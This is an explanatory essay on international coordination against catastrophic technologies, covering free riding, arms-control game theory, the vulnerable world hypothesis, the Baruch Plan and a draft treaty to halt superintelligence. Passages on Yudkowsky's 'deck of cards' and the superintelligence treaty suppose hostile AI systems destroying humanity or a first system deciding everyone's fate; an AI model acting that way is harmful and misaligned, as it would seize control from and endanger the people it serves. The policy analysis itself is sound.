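# Global coordination on catastrophic technological risks: arms races, defection and the need for near-universal participation

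## Risks one state can reduce alone and risks that need every state

Some technologies can do harm far beyond the borders of the state that develops them. Nuclear weapons are the best-known example, but biological and chemical weapons, the industrial gases that thin the ozone layer and the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems raise the same problem to different degrees. Global coordination on catastrophic technological risks is the effort by states to limit these dangers through common rules, usually treaties. It draws on economics, game theory and the history of arms control, and much of the debate is about how many states must join before restraint protects anyone.

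Whether one state can reduce a catastrophic risk alone depends on the risk. One rich state could build a defence against asteroids and make the whole world safer. But if any of ten states could build a certain weapon, and one such weapon would be enough to cause a catastrophe, a ban that only nine of them keep achieves very little. Writers disagree about how to deal with this second kind of risk. Some think a ban must cover every state, some think an agreement among the few states able to build the technology would be enough, and others think states should take what precautions they can without waiting for an agreement.

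### Public goods and free riding

Economists call a benefit a public good if nobody can be excluded from it and one person's use leaves no less for others. The textbook example is a lighthouse, which guides every ship in range whether or not the ship's owner helped pay for it. Protection from a worldwide danger is likewise a public good among states. Deflecting an asteroid headed for Earth would protect every country, including those that spent nothing on the effort.

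Every state therefore has a reason to let others pay, which economists call free riding. Suppose a unit of protection costs 3 to the state that provides it and is worth 2 to each of three states. Together they would gain 6 at a cost of 3, so the unit is worth having. But the state that pays gets back only 2. Each state would rather another paid, and if all three reason this way, none of them pays.

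Inside a country the government deals with this by taxing people and regulating firms. The economist Scott Barrett, whose work supplies much of this field's vocabulary, notes in his chapter for the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006) that no world government can supply a global public good or force states to supply it. An agreement therefore has to be self-enforcing, meaning that its members must find it in their own interest to keep it. He adds that inequality among countries can help. In the example above, if the unit were worth 4 to the largest state instead of 2, that state would pay the 3 whatever the others did. The others would ride free, and everyone would still have the protection.

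### How one state's effort counts towards everyone's safety

Free riding is a bigger obstacle to reducing some risks than others, because states' efforts combine differently from risk to risk. Barrett's *Why Cooperate?* (2007) classifies global public goods by how these efforts combine.

*Why Cooperate?* uses the term "single best effort" for cases where only the largest contribution counts. Deflecting an asteroid is the usual example. In September 2022 the American space agency NASA crashed a spacecraft into Dimorphos, a small moon of an asteroid, and shortened its orbit by about half an hour without needing a treaty. States may still do too little in such cases. In a review of the book, Jonathan Anomaly (2009) points out that several states may be able to provide such a good, and that the leaders of each would prefer that another state pay.

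An aggregate effort depends on the sum of what all states do. Cuts in carbon dioxide emissions add up in this way because a tonne warms the planet equally whichever state emits it. Small states, such as Anomaly's examples of Monaco and Montenegro, hardly affect the total, while large emitters affect it a good deal and have a strong temptation to wait for one another to act. The Kyoto Protocol, a climate treaty of 1997, set limits only for the 38 wealthiest countries. On Barrett's account, as Anomaly reports it, this left more than 150 others free to benefit without making cuts and gave the wealthy countries no assurance that their own cuts would solve the problem. Anomaly thinks this account is incomplete because the cost of compliance matters as well as treaty design, and cutting greenhouse gases is far more expensive than replacing the gases controlled under the Montreal Protocol on the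 ozone layer.

A weakest-link good depends on the smallest contribution any state makes. Disease eradication is a clear example, because a virus that survives in one country can spread back to all the others.

Suppose that three states contribute 5, 3 and 1 units of effort. How much protection do they get?

| Type of shared benefit | What counts | Protection from 5, 3 and 1 | If the state giving 1 stops | If the state giving 5 stops |
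|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single best effort | The largest contribution | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Aggregate effort | The sum | 9 | 8 | 4 |
| Weakest link | The smallest contribution | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The same effort yields 5, 9 or 1 units of protection, depending on how the states' contributions combine. The effect of a state dropping out varies even more. Under a single best effort, the smallest contributor can leave without reducing anyone's protection. Under a weakest link, its departure reduces everyone's protection to zero, including its own, so it has little to gain by free riding. In the weakest-link case, a sixth unit from the state that already gives 5 would add no protection, whereas a second unit from the state that gives 1 would double the protection of all three. The richer states therefore have a selfish reason to pay for the poorest one's effort.

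### Smallpox and its last infected countries

No country could end the risk of smallpox alone. The virus had no animal host, so it would die out once people stopped passing it to one another. Most rich countries had been rid of it for years, but they kept paying for vaccination because a traveller could bring it back, as one did to Yugoslavia in 1972. They could stop safely only when every country was free of the disease. The World Health Organization (WHO) began an intensified campaign in 1967, and by the second half of the 1970s success depended on a few poor countries, some of them at war. Bangladesh had its last case in 1975 and Ethiopia in 1976. The last person to catch smallpox naturally was a hospital cook in Somalia, in October 1977, and the WHO declared the disease eradicated in 1980.

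The secretariat of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods suggests, in its preface to the volume containing Barrett's chapter, that smallpox eradication may have been possible only because of a pause in Sudan's long civil war. The WHO had neither the means nor the authority to stop the fighting. If the pause had come a decade later, other countries might have had to keep vaccinating because of a war they had no part in.

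Barrett nevertheless counts smallpox among the relatively easy successes. One reason may be that no government wanted to keep the disease circulating. The countries that held up the campaign lacked vaccinators, roads or peace, and outsiders could help with at least some of these problems. The campaign could also survive delays, because while one country remained infected, the others could keep vaccinating, at a cost, and try again the next year.

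### Mutual restraint

Barrett gives a separate chapter to mutual restraint, which he describes as "agreeing what states ought not to do". Examples include bans on testing nuclear weapons or building a particular weapon. He distinguishes mutual restraint from coordination on common standards, such as international time, which he discussed in a Carnegie Council talk on *Why Cooperate?* (2007). Once most countries have adopted one system of reckoning time, a country that insists on its own mainly inconveniences itself. Mutual restraint is harder to sustain because a state can gain by breaking the ban.

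A ban on a weapon, like the eradication of smallpox, can fail because of a single state, but the state likely to cause the failure is different. Smallpox persisted where governments were weak, and assistance solved the problem. A state that builds a forbidden weapon is usually strong enough to do so and expects some advantage from it, so assistance would not help. A promise of restraint from a state that has no means of building the weapon also adds little protection, so a treaty can have many signatories and still lack a state whose restraint matters.

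A treaty with one member missing may be a considerable success or nearly worthless, depending on how much harm the missing state can do alone. Suppose ten states could each develop a dangerous technology, and nine hold back while the tenth goes ahead. If each state that goes ahead adds a tenth of the total harm, restraint behaves like an aggregate effort, and the nine remove nine tenths of the danger. If one state is enough to cause the whole harm, they remove none of it. Many real dangers probably lie somewhere between these two cases.

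It is also debatable whether restraint is a public good. Barrett treats bans on human cloning and genetic enhancement as public goods, on the ground that most people oppose reproductive cloning and would benefit from its absence. Anomaly objects that many people have no informed opinion about therapeutic cloning or genetic enhancement, and that Barrett relies on a few pessimistic forecasts to show that these are dangerous. Anomaly values the public goods framework because it deals with outcomes that everyone can recognise as good, whatever their morals. The objection has some force for any technology with large benefits and disputed risks. Nobody wanted smallpox, but a state may sincerely believe that such a technology will do more good than harm, and it will then see a ban as a loss.

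### Solar geoengineering, where one state can act on everyone

With some technologies, the risk is that one state will do too much. Solar geoengineering, for example, would cool the planet by reflecting a little sunlight back into space, most plausibly by spraying fine particles into the upper atmosphere. The 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines did roughly this naturally, and cooled the world by about half a degree Celsius for a year or so. Published estimates put the direct cost of a deliberate programme in the billions of dollars a year, which is much less than the cost of cutting emissions and which quite a few governments could afford.

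In theory, cooling the planet with particles is a single best effort, since one state can supply the cooling for all. But states may want different amounts, and some may want none, because the particles could alter rainfall as well as temperature. Suppose the three states from the earlier example want cooling of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1 degrees. The first can produce 0.5 degrees on its own, which leaves the other two with more cooling than they want and no cheap way to undo it. Economists call the first state a free driver, in contrast to a free rider.

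A large state can make up for free riders by doing all the work itself. This does not work with a free driver, because the other states need it to hold back, so they seek mutual restraint. The same problem arises wherever one state would take a gamble on behalf of all, for instance by creating a dangerous pathogen in order to study it. The state that is most optimistic about the odds is the most likely to go ahead, and other states' caution does not offset its decision.

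### Local, majoritarian and unanimous strategies

Barrett's types describe how efforts combine. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of advanced AI, approached the matter from the planner's side and asked who has to act for a plan to work. His chapter in Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008) distinguishes strategies as follows:

- A local strategy needs enough will, talent and money in one place to get a specific task done.
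- A majoritarian strategy needs most members of some large existing group, such as a legislature, an electorate or the countries of the United Nations, to behave in a certain way.
- A unanimous strategy is one that "can be catastrophically defeated by individual defectors or small groups".

He considers local strategies usually the most plausible, because raising a hundred million dollars, though hard, is much easier than changing the politics of the whole world. Majoritarian strategies sometimes succeed if their backers have decades to build a movement, but he warns that history books cover the movements that won and leave out the far greater number that failed. He calls unanimous strategies unworkable.

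From this he concludes that speeding up a desirable technology is a local strategy, because one well-funded laboratory can do it. Slowing down a dangerous technology takes a majority, and halting it altogether tends to require everyone. He therefore advises people to ask which technologies they want to arrive first, and to use what influence they have over the order. He does not think this is easy either, because defence usually demands more sophistication than attack. Guns came centuries before bulletproof vests, so a laboratory that hurries to build the protection may still finish after the threat has arrived.

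Yudkowsky argued in his chapter that whether cooperation by a majority is enough depends on what a lone defector can do. He supposed that it could be enough for AI if the first powerful system could not do catastrophic damage by itself, and if a majority of "Friendly" systems, his term for AI that is safe and benevolent by design, could protect people from a few hostile ones. Laws that made most developers careful might then suffice. If a single hostile system could destroy humanity despite all the friendly ones, no majority would be large enough, and he compared waiting for disaster to dealing cards until the ace of clubs turns up. He regarded the damage a defector could do as a fact about the technology that people could not change by voting.

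The ranking is persuasive as a rule of thumb, but not every plan that needs universal cooperation is "unworkable". Smallpox eradication needed the cooperation of every infected country, and it succeeded. Yudkowsky's definition arguably allows for this with the word "catastrophically", since a country that failed to vaccinate could delay eradication but not turn the campaign into a disaster. His pessimism fits best where one failure is final and somebody stands to gain from causing it. His defectors may also be individuals or small groups, whereas treaties bind states. A treaty applies to a private laboratory only through the government that has power over it, so a state's ability to police its own laboratories can matter as much as whether it signs.

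### Two games that differ in one number

Two simple models from game theory show when a state would want to defect, and they lead to quite different advice. In both, State A and State B each decide whether to build a dangerous technology or hold back, without knowing what the other will do. Each cell gives A's payoff first and B's second, and higher numbers are better for the state concerned. The numbers are invented, and only their order matters.

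In the prisoner's dilemma, a state that builds alone gets 5:

| Prisoner's dilemma | B restrains | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 4, 4 | 0, 5 |
| **A builds** | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B restrains, A gets 4 by restraining and 5 by building. If B builds, A gets 0 by restraining and 2 by building. A does better by building in either case, and so does B. They therefore both build and get 2 each, although they would have got 4 each if both had restrained. Trust does not change this, because A would build even if it were certain that B would restrain. Barrett (1999) describes a single round of this game without a central authority as "fatal to the collective good".

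In the assurance game, a state that builds alone gets 3. Everything else stays the same:

| Assurance game | B restrains | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A builds** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Now A prefers to restrain if B does, because a payoff of 4 is better than 3. A state might have such preferences if it thought the technology was dangerous even to its owner, or if it wanted the technology only because it feared a rival would get it. If both states restrain, neither has a reason to switch to building. But both can also end up building, with a payoff of 2 each, because a state that expects the other to build will build too.

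Suppose the probability that B shows restraint is *p*. A's average payoff is then 4*p* from restraint and 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*, from building. Restraint is the better choice when 4*p* is greater than 2 + *p*, which means *p* must be above two thirds. A could therefore think B more likely than not to show restraint and still reasonably build. With the prisoner's dilemma payoffs, by the same calculation, *p* would have to be greater than 2, which is impossible.

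The more states there are, the more confident A must be in each one. Suppose that A faces five others, that any one of them building would leave A with the same 0 or 2 as before, and that they decide independently. A then needs to be more than two-thirds sure that all five will restrain, which means about 92 per cent confidence in each. With ten others, the figure is about 96 per cent. Doubts about a few states can therefore unsettle an agreement that every member would like to keep.

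Because states deal with one another repeatedly, they can cooperate even in the prisoner's dilemma. If A builds today, it gains 1 (5 instead of 4). If B responds by building from then on, A loses 2 in every later round (2 instead of 4). The threat of this response is enough to deter A if A values each round at least a third as much as the one before. But if the technology lets the first builder disarm or destroy the others, B cannot respond, and the game has only one round.

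### Cheats, holdouts and withdrawal

A defector is a state that cheats on an agreement it has joined, does what the agreement forbids without ever joining, or withdraws. There are examples of all three in the history of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, under which all but five members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. Iraq cheated by running a secret weapons programme in the 1980s while it was a member. India, Pakistan and Israel are holdouts. They never joined, so they broke no promise under the treaty when they built their weapons. North Korea announced its withdrawal in January 2003, invoking a clause that lets a member leave on three months' notice, after inspectors had already caught it breaking the rules.

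Treaty members need different responses to a state that cheats, one that never joins and one that withdraws. To deal with cheating, they need verification that detects violations early enough for them to respond. Treaty inspectors are of little use against a state that never joined, whose conduct may already be widely known. Members must either give that state a reason to join or decide whether they can accept its staying out. A withdrawing state does give notice, but three months leaves little time to respond if it did most of the preparatory work while still a member.

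## The case that a ban must reach every state

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has survived three holdouts and a withdrawal because the four additional nuclear powers, though unwelcome, did not cause a worldwide catastrophe. With a more dangerous technology, the first defector might cause one. In that case, a treaty that lacked even one capable state (a state that could develop the technology with what it has or can buy) would protect nobody. Several writers have concluded that a ban on such a technology must reach every state, though two of them first took this as a reason to put little trust in bans.

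### Bans that can leak and bans that cannot

*Existential Risks*, a 2002 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom on dangers that could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects, makes an early version of the argument. Bostrom regarded reducing these dangers as a global public good and wanted all people to share the cost fairly. But he thought that even if the cost-sharing worked, measures taken by most countries within their own borders would do little to reduce many of the dangers. He asked whether anyone would be safer if a majority of countries passed laws against a destructive form of nanotechnology but less scrupulous countries went ahead with it.

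He had in mind a machine the size of a bacterium that feeds on organic matter and copies itself. He expected such machines to be much easier to build than a defence against them. Unlike nuclear weapons, they would need no rare isotopes and no large factory that inspectors could find. Nobody has built one, and the example is speculative, but it shows that a ban would have to stop everyone from building a technology if a single failure could not be undone.

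Bostrom contrasted these self-replicating machines with ozone-destroying chemicals, for which he thought an imperfect ban might be enough. Smugglers who evade a ban on such chemicals add only the damage done by the gases they sell. But a single machine that escaped a ban could do as much harm as a thousand, because it could copy itself. He wrote that, for technologies of this kind, "even a single breach could be terminal".

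He also doubted that states could pay every necessary holdout to join, even if a complete treaty would leave them all better off. Suppose five states would each gain 10 from a complete ban and nothing from an incomplete one. Three have signed and two are holding out. Each holdout knows that the treaty is worthless unless it joins, so each asks for a payment of 16. The three signatories would have to pay 32 for a benefit worth 30 to them, so they refuse, and all five states lose the 10 they would have gained. A treaty that still works with one member missing is less exposed to this kind of bargaining, because no single state can block it by refusing to join.

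Bostrom did not recommend a permanent worldwide ban, because he thought it was probably impossible to stop the development of a technology with large commercial value, and exceedingly difficult to make a ban watertight in a world of many independent powers with limited surveillance. He advised states to influence the order in which technologies arrive, as Yudkowsky (2008) later did, and to have defences ready before many states could attack. Until those defences were ready, all states would have to limit the uses of the dangerous machines and monitor compliance. He accepted force as a last resort against a state that refused. On this view, universal control can end once the defences work, but must not lapse before then.

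### The deck of cards

Yudkowsky believes that before nuclear and biological weapons, civilisation could rely on a cooperative majority because no single defector could ruin the whole world. He uses a deck of cards to describe a future in which AI has removed that protection. In that future, one hostile system could destroy humanity despite all the friendly ones, and no system is strong enough to stop people from building more.

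Each new system is then like a card drawn from a shuffled deck in which the ace of clubs means disaster. Careful developers may draw harmless cards for a long time, but they keep drawing. The ace has an even chance of appearing in the first 26 cards and is certain to appear by the 52nd. A small recurring risk adds up in much the same way. An independent 1 per cent chance of catastrophe each year amounts to about a 63 per cent chance over a century.

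Yudkowsky applied the same reasoning to developers who deliberately cap how far their AI systems can improve. Capped systems make no difference to the outcome unless they can defeat uncapped ones or prevent anyone from building them. The same criticism applies to restraint by a treaty's members, which removes the risk from their own systems but not from a defector's.

He did not offer the deck as a forecast. He thought this balance of abilities unlikely, and thought it more likely that the first system to pass some threshold of intelligence would decide what happened to everyone. His plan was therefore to get the first system right, which one group could attempt without anybody else's agreement. The comparison also assumes that nothing stops the dealing. If somebody develops a reliable defence or the yearly risk falls fast enough, the total risk can stay well below certainty.

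### The vulnerable world hypothesis

The fullest version of the argument covers all technologies. Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been shades of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity has not drawn one, and he puts this down to luck. When the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, he could not know how hard it would be to turn into a weapon. A bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a sheet of glass, a metal object and a battery had been enough.

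Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis holds that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from committing serious crimes or reliably solve coordination problems among themselves, and people have widely varying motives, including a few who would destroy civilisation even if doing so greatly harmed them. Bostrom counts an event as devastation if it is at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall in world output of more than half that lasts for over a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

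Bostrom sorts the dangers mainly by who would cause the damage and why:

| Type | Who causes the damage | His example | What would prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A few destructive people among the many who have the means | Easy nuclear weapons | Policing of individuals in every state |
| 2a | A few powerful actors, usually states, with a strong incentive | A safe nuclear first strike | Governance of states |
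| 2b | Very many people and firms, each doing slight harm | Much worse global warming | Governance of states, with ordinary enforcement at home |

In a type 1 case, each act can do limited harm if the act is easy enough. No single person with an easy-to-make nuclear weapon could destroy civilisation, but hundreds of people might each destroy a city. An act that could kill billions would not have to be so easy. Bostrom imagines a semi-skilled team of five that spends a year making a pathogen and needs to release it only once. The threat of punishment would not deter everyone, so the police would have to intercept the rest while they were still preparing.

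Type 2a dangers can arise even when everyone involved is sane. Bostrom imagines a Cold War in which navies could easily track missile submarines and nobody could detect a missile launch in time. Whichever side struck first would survive almost unharmed, and each would know that the other knew it. He also gives an example in which nobody wants to destroy anything. Before the first nuclear test, physicists checked whether the explosion could set fire to the atmosphere and concluded that it could not. If they had instead found a 1 per cent chance, and had needed another ten years of study to settle the matter, they would have wanted to wait but feared that Germany would not. This is a type 2a danger because rivalry, rather than ignorance, would push the physicists to take the risk. A fourth type, which he numbers 0, covers hidden dangers that even well-coordinated states would trigger by mistake.

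In type 2b a few defectors do not matter much. His example is a planet so sensitive to greenhouse gases that it would warm by 15 or 20 degrees Celsius. Even there, dangerous emissions take time to build up, governments can punish polluters afterwards, and the world can tolerate a few who escape punishment. This is a larger-scale version of the ozone case from his earlier paper.

A type 1 danger may require both policing and governance. Bostrom argues that if one malicious use of a biological technique could kill billions, it would be unacceptable for even one state to leave its citizens unmonitored. A well-governed state that refused to monitor them because its constitution protects privacy would still endanger everyone else, and he compares it to a failed state that shelters pirates and terrorists. Domestic policing does little against type 2a dangers and may make them worse. He points out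 that the bloodiest wars between states depended on the states' ability to tax, conscript and persuade their own people.

A ban could reach every state without every state's consent. Bostrom remarks that, for the purposes of the hypothesis, it would be enough if one superpower became so dominant that it could impose protection on the rest of the world in an emergency. Readers who dislike the approach tend to object most to this part.

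### Surveillance and world government

Bostrom describes what thorough policing of individuals might look like. Everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, AI systems watch the recordings, and officers review anything suspicious and can send a drone or a police unit. He estimates that the scheme would cost about 140 US dollars per person per year, less than 1 per cent of world output. He concedes that such a system could help despots put down rebellions and could make ordinary people timid and conventional. If a harmful ideology or special interest captured a world government, there might also be no other state left to show that things could be done better. But he says little about these drawbacks because he considers them well known.

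The economist Robin Hanson (2018), in a blog post also titled *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, objected to this omission. He argued that anyone who looks for new reasons to want more government should look equally hard for new reasons to want less. He also doubted that small groups are becoming more destructive, a claim he had often heard but never seen supported by a data series. The researcher Anders Sandberg, whom he quotes, had found no strong trend in the damage that small actors can do. On one index of lethality per dollar, a nuclear weapon and an AK-47 rifle score about the same, and the heavier weapons need large support teams. Hanson worried more broadly that "bad cases make bad law", and that it may be very hard to weigh unlikely disasters that call for more government against equally unlikely disasters that too much government could cause.

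The physicist Michael Nielsen's *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023) gives a reason not to rely much on past trends. He imagines a planet with an atmosphere of carbon dioxide and sands made of magnesium grains, each with a thin inert coating. Nothing ordinarily burns there, so its inhabitants have never seen a fire. Once they learn enough chemistry, one of them could light the sands with a little oxygen and an intense spark. Burning magnesium can draw oxygen from carbon dioxide, so the fire might consume everything, though Nielsen has made only basic checks of the chemistry. No record of past fires would have warned these people. A missing trend therefore does not refute the hypothesis. But its supporters still lack direct evidence of how likely a black ball is, and they are asking people to give up a great deal of liberty because of that likelihood.

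Nielsen, like Hanson, is uneasy about Bostrom's solution. He calls it extreme, would consider it only if the hypothesis is very probably true and a catastrophic technology is close, and recalls what the Stasi and the KGB did with much cruder surveillance. His alternative is "provably beneficial surveillance", a system with very strong guarantees that it will detect preparations for a catastrophe and leave people at least as free and private as they are now. He is encouraged that most existing surveillance has little outside oversight and no effective competition, because this leaves obvious improvements to try. But he offers no design, and a workable one would have to satisfy foreign governments as well as citizens. A state that distrusted a neighbour's guarantees would presumably demand to check for itself.

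Bostrom answers that his argument supports only the power to suppress acts that a very large majority strongly opposes, not general control over how people live. Less drastic measures would give partial protection against some dangers. For example, governments could screen the staff of certain biology laboratories and have a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order instead of letting anyone buy a machine that makes it. His main reply is that a dangerous discovery might leave only days or hours to respond, while a surveillance system takes years to build and an international agreement can take decades. The Cold War superpowers both accepted that nuclear war was a real danger, yet they achieved only limited disarmament after decades of effort. He therefore suggests that states might build the surveillance system in advance and leave it mostly unused, but he admits that even an idle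 system would make oppression more likely.

The objection is strongest for type 1 dangers, where anyone might defect and the authorities would have to watch everyone. If only states and very large organisations can do the harm, inspectors can concentrate on facilities and stockpiles, with little effect on most people's privacy. But these inspections still need the consent of powerful states, and the first serious attempt to get it failed.

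### The Baruch Plan

In January 1946, when only the United States had nuclear weapons, the United Nations created an Atomic Energy Commission to propose controls. Two months later, advisers to the American government, including the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, finished the Acheson–Lilienthal Report. They doubted that inspectors could police national nuclear industries, because reactors and bombs require much the same materials and plants. They proposed instead that an international authority own the uranium mines and run the dangerous plants. Any state that ran such a plant would then be breaking the rules, so inspectors would not have to guess at its intentions.

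President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the American proposal, and Baruch made it stricter. Speaking to the commission on 14 June 1946, he called for swift and certain punishment of violators and insisted that no permanent member of the Security Council be able to use its veto to protect them. The United States would give up its bombs only in stages, as the controls came into operation. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed instead that states first ban the weapons and destroy existing stocks within three months, then work out the controls.

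Each plan would have left one side exposed. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have had to open its territory and stop its own bomb programme while the United States still had bombs and knew how to make more. Under Gromyko's, the United States would have disarmed with no means of checking that anyone else was keeping the ban. The Soviet Union also refused to give up its veto in the United Nations, where the United States could usually count on a majority. At the end of December the commission approved the American approach by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Although the vote was nearly unanimous, the plan lacked the agreement of the Soviet Union, the other state that mattered most, which could block it in the Security Council.

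The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. Bostrom notes that spies had helped, but that the project would probably have succeeded a year or two later without them. The United States therefore had only a short time in which it could offer to give up its monopoly. Historians still disagree about whether either government would have accepted any workable plan. Stalin's bomb programme was already under way when Baruch spoke, and the United States exploded two bombs at Bikini Atoll in July 1946, during the talks.

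Supporters of universal control can argue that the plan failed because of its terms and the order of its steps, and that better terms might have succeeded. A sceptic can reply that a great power will refuse to give up a decisive weapon whatever the terms. One case cannot settle this, but it does show that universal control can fail without immediate disaster. The world's stockpile grew to a peak of about 70,000 warheads in 1986 and the world survived, though scholars dispute how much of that was luck.

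### A draft treaty to halt superintelligence

In 2008 Yudkowsky thought that halting a technology altogether tended to need an impossible degree of unanimity. In November 2025 researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the organisation that supported his work, published a draft treaty for such a halt. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) would stop all states from developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Scher and colleagues argue that nobody yet knows how to give such a system goals compatible with human survival, and that even a 10 per cent chance of extinction would be unacceptable. They think it could take decades before researchers solve this problem and governments deal with others, such as misuse, and the halt would last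 until then.

Scher and colleagues say that a halt must extend to all countries because, if only the cautious ones stop, the others will carry on. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both halted without worldwide enforcement, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. These estimates come from comparisons of how far different countries' AI models trail the leaders. They cover the time needed to match the most capable systems of late 2025, not the time needed to reach superintelligence, which Scher and colleagues call unclear. A couple of years might still be valuable if people used them to make AI safer, but the danger would then return from another country.

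For the same reason, they want stronger obligations than those of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. They credit that treaty with keeping the number of nuclear powers lower than it might have been, even though four states acquired the bomb outside it. They think partial success would not be enough for superintelligence, and compare its creation by even one non-member to a mass exchange of nuclear weapons. Members would therefore have to prevent its development at home and help, or at least not impede, reasonable efforts to prevent it elsewhere. States that stayed out would lose access to advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them.

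The draft limits the amount of computation that developers may use to train a new AI system, counted in arithmetical operations:

- Above 10²⁴ operations (a one followed by 24 zeros), training is forbidden.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴, developers need approval and inspectors monitor the work.
- Below 10²², developers need no permission.

DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, so training a new model on that scale would take four times the upper limit. People could keep using existing models. Scher and colleagues describe their numbers as best guesses, and chose them cautiously because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system. They would also restrict some research, because better methods could otherwise produce dangerous systems within the limits.

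To make the limits enforceable, member states would find and track AI chips and keep them in monitored facilities. Outside these facilities, nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a leading chip of recent years. Sixteen H100s cost about half a million dollars in 2025. If each performs 5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 16 of them would reach the lower limit in about two weeks and the upper one in about four years. The rule would not stop every small unapproved run, but it would make a run of forbidden size very slow.

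The halt would have to reach every state, but the United States and China would do the most to extend it. They would be the first members of the Executive Council governing the agreement, and other powerful states could be added later. Scher and colleagues chose these two because they lead in AI, and because the agreement can adapt faster if few states have to approve changes to its rules. Baruch asked the weaker of two rivals to give up its veto and trust a hostile majority, whereas this draft would have the two rivals lead together from the start. Other states might well complain that the two leading AI powers had made rules for everyone. Scher and colleagues expect most of them to join anyway, whether for security, for access to AI infrastructure or under the threat of sanctions. They also think a determined coalition could suppress dangerous work in states that stayed out.

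They admit that neither government was worried enough in 2025 to agree to this, and they propose starting with smaller steps such as transparency and confidence-building. They also acknowledge that governments could misuse the power to track chips, monitor training and watch researchers, but they reply that the present course carries a greater risk of tyranny. If a company built a superintelligence that obeyed its owners, they argue, between one and ten people might control the most powerful technology in history. They add that governments already inspect nuclear sites and control exports of sensitive technology, and that narrow legal powers, transparency and shared international control would limit abuse.

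This reply will persuade mainly those who already expect superintelligence soon. Anyone who doubts that it is near will see a definite sacrifice for a speculative benefit. The draft is still far less intrusive than Bostrom's tags. It targets data centres and a group of specialists that Scher and colleagues put in the thousands or tens of thousands. This narrow focus is possible because training a leading AI system still takes thousands of expensive chips. If ordinary computers ever became enough for the task, the danger would change from type 2a to type 1, and the authorities would have to watch millions of private machines. Scher and colleagues are not sure that anyone could do this, and they think it would be wrong to try.

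## The case that an agreement among a few capable states is enough

Few states could gather enough chips to train a leading AI system, so some writers favour an agreement among those few. They argue that only capable states need to restrain themselves, that a handful of governments can negotiate and enforce an agreement that 190 could not, and that these governments can keep the technology from everyone else by controlling the supply of its parts.

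### How small the group can be

Suppose ten states could develop a dangerous technology. Removing the whole danger would be worth 10 to each of them, and restraint costs any state that practises it 6 in lost benefits. The smallest group that gains by restraining itself depends on where the danger comes from:

| Source of the danger | Share that the two largest sources can remove | Smallest group that gains |
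|---|---|---|
| Two leaders cause 45 per cent each and the other eight share the rest | 90 per cent | 2 |
| All ten cause 10 per cent each | 20 per cent | 7 |
| Any one state can cause all of it | None | 10 |

In the first case, a leader gives up 6 by holding back, and gains 4.5 if it does so alone or 9 if both leaders do. The other eight states benefit without holding back, but persuading them all to join would add only 1 to each leader's gain. The leaders can therefore go ahead without them, and no holdout can demand large concessions for signing. In the last case, the agreement needs all ten states.

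Even in the first case, each leader would do best if only the other held back. It would then gain 4.5 without holding back itself, compared with a net gain of 3 if both held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and the threat of a response in later rounds can keep the two cooperating. In *Achieving Cooperation under Anarchy* (1985), the political scientists Robert Axelrod and Robert Keohane argued that such threats work better when there are few players. A state has to know who defected, be able to aim its response at the defector, and find the response worthwhile. In an agreement between two states, a member that discovers a violation knows who committed it. In an agreement among thirty, a member that resumed development to punish one violator would also endanger the 28 that had complied, and each of those might prefer to leave the punishment to another.

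Kenneth Oye's *Explaining Cooperation under Anarchy*, from the same year, adds that more members mean more bargaining and a greater chance that one of them will defect whatever the others do. Two governments have one relationship to manage, ten have 45, and the 193 members of the United Nations have 18,528. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), by the economist Li Gan, cites Axelrod and Keohane for the view that rivals cooperate more easily when the shared stake is large and the players are few, and notes that a pause between the two leading AI powers would meet both conditions.

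Small numbers do not guarantee success, however. The talks of 1946 over the Baruch Plan came down to two states, and they failed.

### The American and Soviet arms treaties

A quarter of a century later, the same two states did agree to limit their weapons. In May 1972, President Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed two agreements in Moscow, less than three weeks after Nixon ordered the mining of North Vietnam's ports. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty allowed each side only two missile defence sites. An interim agreement froze the number of long-range missile launchers for five years. Each side monitored the other by satellite and promised not to interfere with the other's satellites, and a joint commission dealt with complaints in private. The START treaty of 1991 went further by limiting each side to 6,000 strategic warheads, under agreed counting rules, and letting each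 inspect the other's bases.

No other nuclear power signed these treaties. Britain, France and China had far fewer weapons, so the two superpowers could limit most of the world's arsenal on their own. In 1972 the Soviet Union claimed the right to build more missile submarines if America's NATO allies built more, and the United States rejected the claim. But the allied forces were too small for this dispute to prevent an agreement. The world's stockpile has fallen from its Cold War peak to about 12,000 warheads, though much of the decline is due to the end of the Cold War.

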